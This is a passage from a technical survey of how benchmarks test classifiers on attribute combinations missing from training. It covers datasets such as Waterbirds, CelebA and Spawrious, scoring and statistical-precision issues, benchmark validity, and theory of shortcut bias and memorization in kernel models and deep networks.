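Mahajan and colleagues applied the procedure to four more datasets. They also used a sixth, NICO++, which already lacks some combinations. The sizes below are from before any deletion.

| Dataset | Classes | Other attribute | Groups | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird, landbird | Land or water background | 4 | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |
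| CelebA | Blond, not blond | Female or male | 4 | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 |
| MetaShift | Cat, dog | Indoor or outdoor background | 4 | 2,276 | 349 | 874 |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, neutral, contradiction | Negation word present or absent | 6 | 206,175 | 82,462 | 123,712 |
| CivilComments | Toxic, not toxic | Eight demographic identities | 16 | 148,304 | 24,278 | 71,854 |
| NICO++ | 60 kinds of object | Six contexts | 360 | 62,657 | 8,726 | 17,483 |

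CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. About 94% of the blond people in its training set are women, and the smallest group is the 1,387 blond men. The test set has the same skew, with only 180 blond men among almost 20,000 images, and researchers can't add more by pasting images together. MetaShift, by far the smallest of the six datasets, has ordinary photographs of pets, in which cats tend to be indoors and dogs outdoors.

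MultiNLI and CivilComments show that the method also works for text. In MultiNLI, each example is a pair of sentences, and the classifier decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The people paid to write the contradictions often added a negation. As a result, 76% of the training pairs whose second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" are contradictions. The official test labels are not public, because an online leaderboard uses them for scoring. Sagawa and colleagues could not compute accuracy by group without them, so they pooled the public data and split it at random into 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. Even the smallest group, entailments with a negation word, has 1,521 training pairs and 886 test pairs.

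CivilComments contains internet comments that mention a demographic identity (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, another religion, Black or White), and the classifier has to recognise the toxic ones. Dropping a group from the training data creates a new shortcut. For example, if all toxic comments that mention Muslims are removed, a mention of Muslims perfectly predicts that a comment is not toxic. Testing a single method on 16 versions of the dataset, with five settings for each, takes 80 training runs, not counting repeats to average out chance.

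The NICO++ training set already lacks 23 of the 360 combinations, so it needs no deletions. But the standard validation set contains all 360, so Mahajan and colleagues don't count the original benchmark as a test of compositional shift. They remove the 23 from the validation set. This gives a single version of the dataset with 23 combinations missing, unlike the other datasets, which have many versions that each leave out one combination. Judging from the split sizes, the test set has an average of about 28 images for each of the 23 combinations, compared with 50 for the others.

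Papers can use the same dataset to test different shifts, so a reader has to list the combinations in each split to know what a result means. *HSFM* (2026) also uses MetaShift, but trains on cats on sofas and beds and dogs on benches and bikes, and tests on cats and dogs on shelves. No training image has a shelf, so this is a test of a new attribute value. All 81 validation images have shelves, however, so any tuning on them uses the background that is supposed to be new. Similarly, *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses only the foxes and wolves from NICO++, trains on four contexts and tests on the other two, autumn and dim light.

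### Pasted, natural or generated images

Pasting gives the tester full control over the groups but breaks the link between the setting and the animal's appearance. Natural photographs keep that link, but the tester has to accept whatever groups they contain, some of which will be tiny.

Generated images can avoid this trade-off. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4 to make 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. They wrote the prompts from a template that specified the breed and location, and varied the fur colour, pose and time of day to give 72 variants of each pairing. They then captioned every picture with a second program and discarded those whose captions lacked key words such as "dog". Since the training and test pictures come from the same template, a given combination should look the same in both,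 as the definition of compositional shift requires. However, some labels may be wrong, because a caption that mentions a dog doesn't confirm that the generator drew the right breed.

Lynch and colleagues built the benchmark because they found Waterbirds and CelebA too easy. Group DRO, which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, already reached 90.5% worst-group accuracy. They also objected that with two classes a classifier is often right by luck, and that each class is associated with just one background. The first objection is weaker when a group is missing from training, because group DRO has no examples of that group to concentrate on, but the other two still apply.

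Spawrious comes in two types. In the *one-to-one* type, each breed has a main background of its own, and all breeds share a second, rarer one. The easy version looks like this:

| Breed | Main training background | Shared training background | Test background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Desert | Beach | Dirt |
| Dachshund | Jungle | Beach | Snow |
| Labrador | Dirt | Beach | Desert |
| Corgi | Snow | Beach | Jungle |

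The main background accounts for 97% of each breed's images in one part of the training data and 87% in the other. The few beach pictures connect the whole graph, so all four test combinations are in the hull. A bulldog on dirt, for instance, is (bulldog, beach) − (labrador, beach) + (labrador, dirt).

In the *many-to-many* type, each pair of breeds appears with one pair of backgrounds in training. In the easy version, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on dirt and in the jungle, labradors and corgis appear in snow and on the beach, and the test swaps the backgrounds. The training graph has two separate pieces, and none of the eight test combinations is in the hull. A classifier that used the background to pick the pair of breeds, and then the dog to choose within the pair, would be right on every training image and wrong on every test image.

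The benchmark's two types measure different things. The one-to-one type tests whether a classifier uses evidence in the training data. In the many-to-many type, the training labels don't determine the answer, so the result depends on the network's design and pretraining.

In the medium one-to-one version, one of the four test combinations includes a new attribute value, which is a flaw in a test of unseen combinations. The test corgis stand in snow, but no training image of any breed has a snow background.

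Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by trying different assignments of backgrounds and grading them by how well ordinary training (ERM) did, without a theory of why some were harder. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026), which uses Spawrious as a test of unseen combinations, describes the levels in the same way. Because the hard version was selected for being hard for ERM, a new method has some advantage when it is compared with ERM on that version.

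### More than two attributes

With two attributes, a tester can draw the whole grid of combinations and knows which shortcut to look for. But real images vary in many ways at once, and a classifier may pick up several shortcuts.

Mahajan and colleagues made a harder version of CelebA by adding eyeglasses, hats and earrings to the existing attributes of hair colour and gender. Five attributes with two values each give 32 groups, which they again dropped one at a time. Their own method handles each attribute separately. For the methods they compared it with, they merged the four spurious attributes into one with 16 values. In the merged version, "man with glasses" and "man with glasses and a hat" are separate values, with no record of what they have in common. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of knowing the individual attributes as well as the merits of each method.

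Extra attributes also split small groups into smaller ones. The 180 blond men in the test set now fall into eight groups, averaging 22.5 men each. The group with a hat, glasses and earrings is presumably much smaller than average.

One can also hold out many combinations at once. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026), which studies image generators, describes CelebA images with 14 binary attributes. It uses 74 of the 16,384 possible combinations and holds out 23 of those 74. Each of the 23 differs from some training combination in only one attribute, so none is far from the training data.

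### Choosing the held-out combinations systematically

A tester can control how far missing combinations lie from the training data. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, measure this distance with a *compositional similarity index*, $c$. For each test combination, they find the training combination that shares the most attribute values with it and count the shared values. The index is the lowest count that the split allows. With $I$ attributes, $c = I$ is an ordinary test on familiar combinations, and $c = 0$ allows test inputs whose values never occurred in training. Compositional shift covers values from $c = 1$ to $c = I - 1$.

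Dropping one of the 32 CelebA groups gives $c = 4$, the mildest possible gap with five attributes. With two attributes, $c$ can only be 1.

To create a split with a chosen $c$, they reserve some values of each attribute. They then go through every set of $c + 1$ attributes and move an input to the test set if its values for all the attributes in the set are reserved. Suppose there are three attributes with four values each, which makes 64 combinations, and two values of each attribute are reserved:

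- For $c = 2$, the test set gets the 8 combinations in which all three values are reserved. Each of them differs from some training combination in a single value.
- For $c = 1$, it gets the 32 combinations in which at least two values are reserved. No two reserved values ever occur together in training, so a combination of three reserved values shares only one value with its nearest training combination.

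In this example, the harder split also has less training data, which could by itself lower accuracy. Camposampiero and colleagues avoid this by adjusting how many values they reserve, so that the amount of training data stays about the same. Reserving three of the four values for $c = 2$, for example, would hold out 27 combinations instead of 8.

The single split takes one training run per model. The older method holds out combinations of two attributes at a time and trains a new model for every pair, so six attributes take 15 runs. In a comparison of the two, accuracy was 11.6% lower on average with the single split, partly because it held out 40% of the data instead of 10%. But the main differences between types of network were the same, so the single split seems good enough for comparing models.

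They trained more than 5,000 models on six datasets, most of them computer-drawn. They also tried choosing settings by criteria designed for unseen combinations, but none worked better than ordinary validation on familiar ones. Accuracy generally rose with $c$, so accuracies "on unseen combinations" from two different papers may come from tasks of quite different difficulty.

The approach requires labels for every relevant attribute and a nearly complete grid to cut from, so it suits computer-drawn images much better than collections like NICO++. The index also doesn't show whether the training data determine the test combinations. In the paper's splits with $c \geq 1$, the training data include a base combination and every one-attribute change to it, which is enough to put the whole grid in the hull. Other splits with the same index can lack this property. Both easy versions of Spawrious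 have $c = 1$, for example, but the training data determine all the test combinations in the one-to-one version and none in the many-to-many version. Test designers should therefore run the rank check as well as compute the index.

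## Scoring the test and checking that it is sound

A dropped-group test gives one accuracy for each group in the test set, and these can be turned into a score in several ways. Below, $a_g$ is the accuracy on group $g$, $n_g$ is the number of test images in that group, $n$ is the size of the test set and $G$ is the number of groups.

- *Average accuracy* is the share of all test images that the classifier gets right, $\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n} a_g$.
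- *Group-balanced accuracy* counts every group equally, $\frac{1}{G}\sum_g a_g$.
- *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest of the group accuracies, $\min_g a_g$.
- *Missing-group accuracy* is $a_g$ for the group that was absent from training.

The following example uses the real sizes of the Waterbirds test groups, but the accuracies are invented:

| Group | Test images | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|
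| Landbirds on land | 2,255 | 97% |
| Landbirds on water | 2,255 | 90% |
| Waterbirds on land | 642 | 40% |
| Waterbirds on water | 642 | 85% |

The average accuracy is 86.6%, the balanced accuracy is 78% and the worst-group accuracy is 40%. The average is high because landbirds make up 78% of the test images.

Some papers use "average accuracy" differently. Rudner and colleagues, following Sagawa and colleagues, weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training data, which estimates accuracy on new data with the same mix of groups. In the example, this gives 93.4%. In a dropped-group test, the missing group's training share is zero, so its accuracy doesn't affect the result. With waterbirds on land removed from the training data, the weighted average would be 94.1% even if the classifier got all of them wrong.

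### Why the worst group may not be the missing one

If waterbirds on land are the missing group in the example, the worst-group and missing-group accuracies are both 40%. If the tester had removed landbirds on water instead, the missing-group accuracy would be 90%, and the 40% would be the accuracy on waterbirds on land, a group with 56 training images. The worst-group accuracy would be the same in both cases, although in the second the classifier would have a problem with a rare group and almost none with the missing one.

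A report should give worst-group accuracy as well as missing-group accuracy, and preferably the accuracy on every group. If waterbirds on land are the missing group, a classifier that answers "waterbird" for every bird on land gets 100% on that group. It also gets 0% on landbirds on land, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

Even the two together can miss a loss of precision. The precision for a class is the share of the classifier's answers naming that class that are right, and worst-case precision is the lowest precision for any class. Yang and colleagues found that worst-case precision tends to fall as worst-group accuracy rises. Suppose a new version of the classifier in the invented example answers "waterbird" more readily and gets 85%, 80%, 80% and 95% on the four groups, in the order of the table. Worst-group accuracy doubles to 80%, but precision for waterbirds drops from 73% to 59%.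 Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious a false "waterbird" is for the user.

### Combining the results for several dropped groups

A tester who drops each group in turn gets a separate set of scores for each scenario. The tester can report the mean over scenarios or the worst scenario, and the two can lead to different conclusions.

On Waterbirds, Mahajan and colleagues report almost the same mean worst-group accuracy for ordinary training (43.0%) and group DRO (42.3%), but the results for individual scenarios are very different. With waterbirds on land missing, group DRO reaches 67.0% and ordinary training 38.3%. With landbirds on water missing, the worst scenario for both methods, group DRO reaches 11.7% and ordinary training 28.0%. The mean suits users who consider each gap equally likely, the worst scenario suits those who need a guarantee, and the scenario most like their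 own suits those who already know which kind of group is missing.

Different methods can have different worst scenarios, so comparing these figures may mean comparing two different tests. Mahajan and colleagues compare their method's worst result on Waterbirds (73.0%) with that of a competing method, logit correction (69.0%), and attribute both to removing landbirds on water. According to their detailed results, however, the 69.0% comes from removing waterbirds on water, and logit correction gets 72.0% when landbirds on water are removed. The standard errors in that scenario are 4.2 and 5.8 points, so the results don't show which method is better in it.

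### How precise the scores are

An accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ images has a sampling error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

At 70% accuracy, the sampling error is 1.8 percentage points for the 642 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds test set and 3.4 points for the 180 blond men in the CelebA test set. The true accuracy lies within two sampling errors of the measured accuracy about 95% of the time, so a measured 70% on the blond men is compatible with a true accuracy of about 63% to 77%.

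Accuracy on one of the 23 missing NICO++ combinations, with about 28 test images, has a sampling error of 8.7 points. Pooling all 23 reduces the error to 1.8 points, so the pooled score is much more informative than the accuracy on any one combination.

Taking the minimum over many groups biases the score downward. If a classifier had a true accuracy of 85% on each of the 360 NICO++ combinations, with 50 test images for each, its measured worst-group accuracy would be just under 70% by chance alone. Ordinary training gets 35.3%, so some combinations really are harder. But worst-group accuracy tends to be lower the more groups a dataset has, so it isn't comparable across datasets with different numbers of groups.

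The errors printed in papers usually don't measure sampling error. Mahajan and colleagues train each method three times with different random seeds and report the standard error over those runs. This leaves out sampling error because every run uses the same test images. For example, with blond men missing from CelebA's training data, they report a worst-group accuracy of 51.7% for group DRO, with an error of 1.2 points. The worst group must be the 180 blond men, because the average accuracy is 95% and would be lower if a larger group scored so badly. The sampling error for this group is 3.7 points, three times the printed error.

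Comparisons between methods can be more precise than this suggests, because both methods are tested on the same images. Only the images on which they disagree affect the difference between their scores. Suppose that, of the 180 blond men, method A alone is right on 15 and method B alone on 5. A is then ahead by 5.6 points, with a sampling error of about 2.4 points. The error would be nearly 5 points if the methods had been tested on separate sets of images. Researchers need to publish the prediction for each image to allow this calculation.

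### Model selection that uses the missing group

A dropped-group test is only fair if the missing group is not used to choose the settings. The most direct sign of a leak is the size of the validation set. With waterbirds on land removed, it should have 1,066 images. If it has 1,199, the group is still there. Another sign is that the settings were chosen by worst-group validation accuracy on the standard split.

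One can check how much a leak matters by repeating the selection without the group and comparing the results. Model selection can have a large effect. Yang and colleagues compared rules for deciding when to stop training with an ideal rule that always picks the point with the highest worst-group accuracy. On average across six datasets, stopping at the highest overall validation accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the ideal rule's. Stopping at the highest accuracy on the worst *class*, which requires no attribute labels, gave one only 1.8 points below.

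All six datasets have training examples of every group, so the second figure may be too optimistic for a dropped-group test. If the validation set has no waterbirds on land, accuracy on the waterbird class is measured only on waterbirds on water, and a classifier that recognises waterbirds only on water could score 100% on that class.

Information can also leak from the test set if researchers keep adjusting a method until its score on the missing group improves. One remedy is to finalize the method before testing it on dropped groups or datasets that were not used to design it.

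### Separating a missing combination from a shrunken class

Removing a large group also leaves its class short of examples: without the waterbirds on water, the number of training waterbirds falls from 1,113 to 56. The sign that this shortage is to blame is low accuracy across the whole class, including the group that is still in training. Mahajan and colleagues report average, balanced and worst-group accuracy for each scenario but no figures for individual groups. On Waterbirds, one can work out some of them, because the two groups within each class have equal numbers of test images. Let $L$ be the mean accuracy on the two landbird groups and $W$ the mean on the two waterbird groups. Then

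$$\text{average} = 0.778\,L + 0.222\,W, \qquad \text{balanced} = \frac{L + W}{2}.$$

With waterbirds on water removed, ordinary training gives an average accuracy of 86.3% and a balanced accuracy of 69.3%. Solving the equations gives a landbird accuracy of $L \approx 99.8\%$ and a waterbird accuracy of $W \approx 39\%$. The worst-group accuracy is 38.7%, so both waterbird groups must be near 39%. The classifier does no better on waterbirds on land, which it saw in training, than on the missing combination, because it labels most birds as landbirds on either background.

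The same calculation for the other scenarios gives:

| Group removed | Mean accuracy on landbirds | Mean accuracy on waterbirds | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 67% | 97% | 67% |
| Landbirds on water | 64% | 80% | 28% |
| Waterbirds on land | 89% | 67% | 38% |
| Waterbirds on water | 100% | 39% | 39% |

When either of the two large groups is missing, the classifier does about equally badly on both groups of the affected class, so these two of the four scenarios look like tests of a shrunken class. When either small group is missing, accuracy differs widely between the two groups, as one would expect from a classifier that relies on the background. With waterbirds on land removed, for instance, accuracy is 38% on one waterbird group and must be about 96% on the other.

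A size-matched control can separate the effect of the missing combination from the effect of having few waterbirds. For waterbirds on water, the tester trains a second classifier on the same landbirds and 56 waterbirds, 28 from each background. Both training sets then have 3,738 images and the same class sizes, and differ only in the combinations they contain. If the control is much more accurate on waterbirds on water, the gap is due to never having seen the combination. If both do equally badly, the shortage of waterbirds is enough to explain the result. The tester should tune both classifiers on the same reduced validation set and repeat the control with several random draws, since 28 images are a small sample.

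When landbirds on land are held out, the size-matched control has 92 landbirds on each background. The small groups hardly need a control, because removing the 56 waterbirds on land still leaves 1,057 waterbirds. Mahajan and colleagues compare their results with training on the full dataset, but that comparison can't replace a size-matched control, because the full dataset also has more examples of the class than the training set with the group removed.

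The problem is worse in MultiNLI. Removing the entailments without a negation word leaves only 1,521 entailments in training. In all three scenarios that remove a group without negation words, ordinary training gives a worst-group accuracy below 1%. These failures are weak evidence about unseen combinations until someone runs the control.

### Wrong labels and changes within a group

*MaskTune* (Asgari et al., 2022) pointed out that the Waterbirds dataset mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds: the western wood-pewee, eastern towhee and western meadowlark.

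The mistake affected an experiment in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* by Jo, Kim and Chae (2025). To make Waterbirds harder, they restricted the waterbirds on land to waterfowl in the training set and seabirds in the test set. Group DRO should have done worse on this version, but its worst-group accuracy was 91.7%, compared with 90.6% on the original dataset, because they had corrected the three species only in the harder version. After they corrected the original too, group DRO reached 94.1% on it, higher than on the harder version.

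A higher score on a harder test is therefore one sign of label errors. Listing the species in each class and looking at the images that most classifiers get wrong is a more direct check. CUB has about 59 photographs per species, so the three mislabelled species make up roughly 7% of all waterbirds in the dataset. If they are spread evenly, a classifier that recognised every bird correctly would score only about 93% on waterbirds, though a classifier could score higher by learning the wrong labels from the training set. Small differences between methods that score above 90% therefore mean little unless the labels have been corrected. If a method scores 38% on waterbirds on land, however, label errors can explain only a few points of the shortfall.

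Jo and colleagues also show that a change within a group can sharply lower accuracy. In CelebA, they trained on blond men without glasses and tested on blond men with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8%, even though blond men were in the training data. If the test images of a missing group also differ from the rest of the dataset in another way, such as glasses, a low score may have little to do with the missing combination.

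Someone who has created the gap by deleting images can check for such a difference by training a separate classifier to tell the deleted images from the test images of the same group. If this classifier does no better than chance on fresh images, there is no sign of a difference. If it succeeds, the low score on the missing group needs another explanation besides the new combination.

### Whether the benchmark measures the right thing

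A test can be free of all these errors and still be a poor guide to which method to use. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) used worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues had published for many methods to check whether the same methods did well on different benchmarks with standard splits. Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly, and the scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. The best method on Waterbirds, which retrains only the last layer of the network, was second worst on NICO++.

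This reversal doesn't appear in Yang and colleagues' results for methods that have no attribute labels at all, where the same method comes first on both datasets, with 89.0% and 38.0%. Scores on NICO++ also vary by about 4 points between runs for several methods, so rankings there are unreliable.

Bell and colleagues propose three conditions for a valid benchmark:

1. *ERM failure*: ordinary training does much worse on some groups than on others.
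2. *Discriminative power*: different methods get different worst-group accuracies.
3. *Convergent validity*: the benchmark ranks methods much as similar benchmarks do, and differently from dissimilar ones.

The third condition requires a measure of similarity. They use

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the inputs and labels of the worst test group. $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is a network with ordinary training, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same network trained with weights that make up for unequal group sizes. A high $K$ means that reweighting helps the worst group a great deal, so the spurious correlation is probably a large part of the difficulty. A $K$ near or below zero suggests that something else makes the group hard. As a check, they added noise to the backgrounds in Waterbirds, which makes the shortcut less useful, and $K$ fell.

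Their results include the following:

| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread across groups, ordinary training | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

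The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column measures how strongly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in $K$ grows, so higher is better. Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments, MetaShift, NICO++ and the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert meet all three conditions. MultiNLI fails the third, and ImageNetBG, which tests object recognition with changed backgrounds, fails all three. The conditions have no fixed cut-offs, and MetaShift is a borderline case.

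Bell and colleagues advise against averaging a method's scores over every available benchmark. One should average over the valid ones only, or compute $K$ for one's own data and use the method that does best on the valid benchmark with the closest $K$. In their trial, the closest benchmark led to a choice at least as good as the alternatives on five of eight datasets. But the gains were small. Compared with averaging over all benchmarks, the closest-benchmark rule gained about 0.3 points on average over the eight, and averaging over valid benchmarks gained 0.8. On MetaShift, the closest-benchmark rule lost 3.6 points. Leaving out invalid benchmarks is therefore the better-supported half of the advice. (They also hold that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, because its binary gender labels reinforce views that can harm people who don't fit them.)

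Later work has raised similar doubts about a wider class of tests. On many benchmarks with shifted test data, models that do better on ordinary data also do better on the shifted data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test sets for coherent subsets and found some where this pattern doesn't hold. They showed that pooling different kinds of test examples can produce the pattern, so it doesn't establish that spurious correlations do little harm. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2026) argues that many such benchmarks don't contain the harmful shifts they are supposed to test.

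The first two of Bell and colleagues' conditions apply directly to dropped-group tests and should be checked for each scenario. Some scenarios fail the first condition. Removing non-blond men from CelebA raises the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from 52.0% to 86.7%, and removing indoor cats from MetaShift raises it from 63.0% to 80.3%. Both deletions remove a large group that supported the original shortcut. Such scenarios are of little use for comparing remedies, and they raise the mean for ordinary training.

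Mahajan and colleagues' version of NICO++ does poorly on the second condition. Seven of their eight methods have worst-group accuracies between 33.0% and 40.3%, with standard errors of up to 4.3 points, so the test barely distinguishes them.

The third condition is harder to apply when a group is missing, because $K$ depends on a reweighted network, and no weight can make up for a group with no examples. One can compute $K$ on the full dataset before deleting anything, but the result describes the original shortcut. Deleting a group may strengthen that shortcut, weaken it or create a new one. Until there is a version of $K$ for missing groups, it is more practical to check whether a method's advantage persists across several scenarios that pass the first two conditions and have size-matched controls.

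## How classifiers fail on unseen combinations and how to tell the failures apart

A low score on a group missing from training can have several causes that need different fixes. One affects even a perfect learner with unlimited data. The four Gaussian clouds of Mahajan and colleagues are simple enough that we can calculate its effect exactly.

As before, the points $(x_1, x_2)$ of each group form a round cloud centred on its attribute values $(z_1, z_2)$, and the group $(-1,-1)$ is missing from training. Each cloud has a variance of 1 in every direction, and the three seen groups are equally common.

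Because the clouds have the same size and shape, the most probable group for a point is the one with the nearest centre. The centre $(1,1)$ is nearer than $(-1,1)$ when $x_1 > 0$, and nearer than $(1,-1)$ when $x_2 > 0$. The centre $(1,-1)$ is nearer than $(-1,1)$ when $x_1 > x_2$. These comparisons divide the plane into three regions:

| Most probable group | Region |
|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | $x_1 > 0$ and $x_2 > 0$ |
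| $(1,-1)$ | $x_2 < 0$ and $x_1 > x_2$ |
| $(-1,1)$ | $x_1 < 0$ and $x_2 > x_1$ |

About 71% of the missing cloud lies in the lower-left quadrant, which the diagonal splits between the two neighbouring groups.

Suppose a classifier reads the first attribute off the most probable group. It answers −1 only in the last region of the table. Half of the missing cloud lies above the diagonal, where $x_2 > x_1$, but a few of those points have a positive $x_1$ and get the answer +1. The accuracy on the missing group is therefore

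$$\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi(-1)^2 \approx 0.487,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If all four groups are known and equally common, the best rule answers −1 whenever $x_1 < 0$. It is right on $\Phi(1) \approx 84.1\%$ of the same points. The three-group classifier gets 85% on the familiar group $(1,1)$, which gives no hint of the problem. (Adding up the group probabilities, which is the best way to name a single attribute on the training mixture, does slightly worse on the missing group, at about 46%.)

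Moving the clouds apart doesn't help the three-group classifier. With centres at ±3, it still gets 50% of the missing group right, while the four-group rule gets 99.9%. Its accuracy depends on how visible the two attributes are relative to each other. If the centres are at $(\pm 1, \pm 2)$, which makes the second attribute twice as visible as the first, the dividing line tilts and the accuracy on the first attribute drops to about 9%. With centres at $(\pm 2, \pm 1)$, it is about 91%.

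### Giving the missing group no probability

The classifier in this example models its training data correctly. The missing group has a prior probability of zero in that data, so the correct probability for it is zero at every point, and the classifier has to assign each member of that group to a neighbouring group it saw in training.

A classifier that only names the bird has the same problem. Without waterbirds on land in the training data, the only waterbirds are those on water, so

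$$p(\text{waterbird} \mid x) = p(\text{waterbird, water} \mid x).$$

An image of a duck in a forest has the same kind of bird as images of waterbirds on water, and the same kind of background as images of landbirds on land. If the background is the stronger evidence, the best answer for the training mixture is "landbird".

If this is the cause, the classifier has used the evidence about the bird, but the background has outweighed it. One can check this by ranking all birds on land by their score for "waterbird". If most waterbirds rank above most landbirds, the score reflects the bird. In the Gaussian example, at least 84% of pairs with one point from the missing group and one from $(1,-1)$ are in the right order, although the classifier gets only about half of the missing group right. If a classifier predicts whole groups, another sign is that it usually gets exactly one of the two attributes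 right on the missing group.

### Following the spurious attribute

A real network may rely on the background more than the training mixture justifies. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) summarises theoretical work that traces this to the usual cross-entropy loss. Training with this loss favours max-margin solutions, which separate the classes by the widest possible gap. For the large Waterbirds groups, a rule that uses both the bird and the background can give a wider gap than one that uses the bird alone. The network can therefore give weight to the background even when the bird is enough to classify every image.

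Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, call a related effect *shortcut bias*. They study kernel models, which turn each input into fixed features and learn only a weighted sum of them. Gradient descent finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that fit the training data. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like these models.

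One of their tasks has a context and two features, A and B. Feature A determines the answer in context 1, and feature B determines it in context 2. Each feature has six values, three for category 1 and three for category 2. The hardest version removes every combination in which A indicates category 2 and B indicates category 1, which leaves 54 of the 72 combinations for training. A shortcut that ignores both features and answers "category 1" in context 1 and "category 2" in context 2 is right on 36 of the 54 (67%) but wrong on all 18 removed combinations.

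The kernel models got either all or none of the removed combinations right. In the hardest version, they succeeded only if their features represented pairs of values strongly relative to single values. The models that failed used the context as a shortcut where it gave the right answer and memorised the remaining training cases. In milder versions, where this shortcut is right on 56% or 51% of the training combinations, a much wider range of models succeeded.

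Lippl and Stachenfeld then tested deep networks on image versions of the task, using convolutional networks for handwritten digits, and residual networks and vision transformers for small photographs. All three types did better than chance in the milder versions and worse than chance in the hardest one. A network that had simply failed to learn the rule would score near chance, so a score below chance suggests a shortcut. When waterbirds on land are left out of Waterbirds, the background alone gives the right answer for 96% of the training images, so the training data favors the shortcut much more strongly than in any of these tests.

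The telltale sign that a classifier relies on a spurious attribute is a confident wrong answer that matches the label usually paired with that attribute. The best way to confirm this is to change only that attribute. In Waterbirds, one can paste the same bird onto both backgrounds and count how often the answer changes. A correlation in the data doesn't establish the cause, because a model may rely on only some of the attributes that correlate with its labels, as *UNMASK* (2026) points out for text classifiers.

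### Memorising combinations instead of their parts

A network can also fit the training data by learning a separate answer for each combination. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that, for two attributes, their kernel models give a seen combination the score

$$f(z_1, z_2) = f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2) + f_{12}(z_1, z_2).$$

Finding the smallest weights tends to spread the answer over all three terms. The last term is missing for an unseen combination, so the model loses the part of the answer in that term. This loss is called a *memorization leak*. The proof assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many attribute values they share.

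In their simplest test, two inputs stand for numbers from −4 to 4 and the model has to predict the sum. The training data contain only pairs with at least one zero. The model learns these perfectly, but its predictions for new pairs are too small by a constant factor:

$$m = \frac{p\,s}{1 + (p-2)\,s}$$

Here $p$ is how many of the numbers appear with every partner in training, and $s$ is the share of the features' strength that represents each input on its own. The remaining share, $1 - 2s$, represents the pair as a whole. If $s = 0.4$ and only zero appears with every partner ($p = 1$), $m$ is 0.67, so the model predicts 4 when the true sum is 6. If three numbers do ($p = 3$), $m$ rises to 0.86.

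Deep networks showed the same compression when the numbers were shown as images. Placing two digits further apart made the convolutional network represent them more separately, and its predictions became less compressed. Training on more combinations also reduced compression, as the formula implies. However, distance had much less effect on vision transformers, and one of the larger training sets gave more compression than predicted. The theory describes the direction of these effects in deep networks but doesn't bound their size.

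A leak by itself makes a classifier less sure of the right answer without reversing it. Together with a shortcut, it can do more damage, as one can see by applying a kernel model to the three seen Waterbirds groups. Let the target be +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. Two images have a similarity of $b$ if they share only the bird type, $g$ if they share only the background, 1 if they share both and 0 if they share neither. The remainder, $c = 1 - b - g$, is the strength of the features for whole combinations. (Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that $b$ and $g$ are equal, but the calculation doesn't need this.) The smallest weights that fit the three groups give the missing waterbirds on land the score

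$$f = b - g + \frac{2bg\,(1 - b + g)}{1 - b^2 - g^2}.$$

| Bird, $b$ | Background, $g$ | Whole combination, $c$ | Score for waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.21 |

If the model can't memorise combinations ($c = 0$), the score is perfect even when the background is nine times as prominent as the bird, because landbirds on water contradict the background rule and the model can fit them only by using the bird. If it can memorise combinations, it can treat landbirds on water as an exception and use the background elsewhere. In the last row, the model does this and misclassifies waterbirds on land.

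Networks can also memorise individual images. When Sagawa and colleagues made the penalty on large parameters 10,000 times stronger, their standard Waterbirds network could no longer fit every training image. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 100% to 35.7% on the training images and from 60.0% to 21.3% on the test images. With the original penalty, the network had evidently fitted many images in the small groups without learning a rule that covered each group as a whole.

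A large gap between training and test accuracy on the small seen groups is a sign that the network has memorised images. Memorised combinations are harder to spot, because the network may still do well on new images from every seen group. On the missing group, its scores are typically on the correct side of the cut-off but closer to it than usual.

### Features whose direction depends on the other attribute

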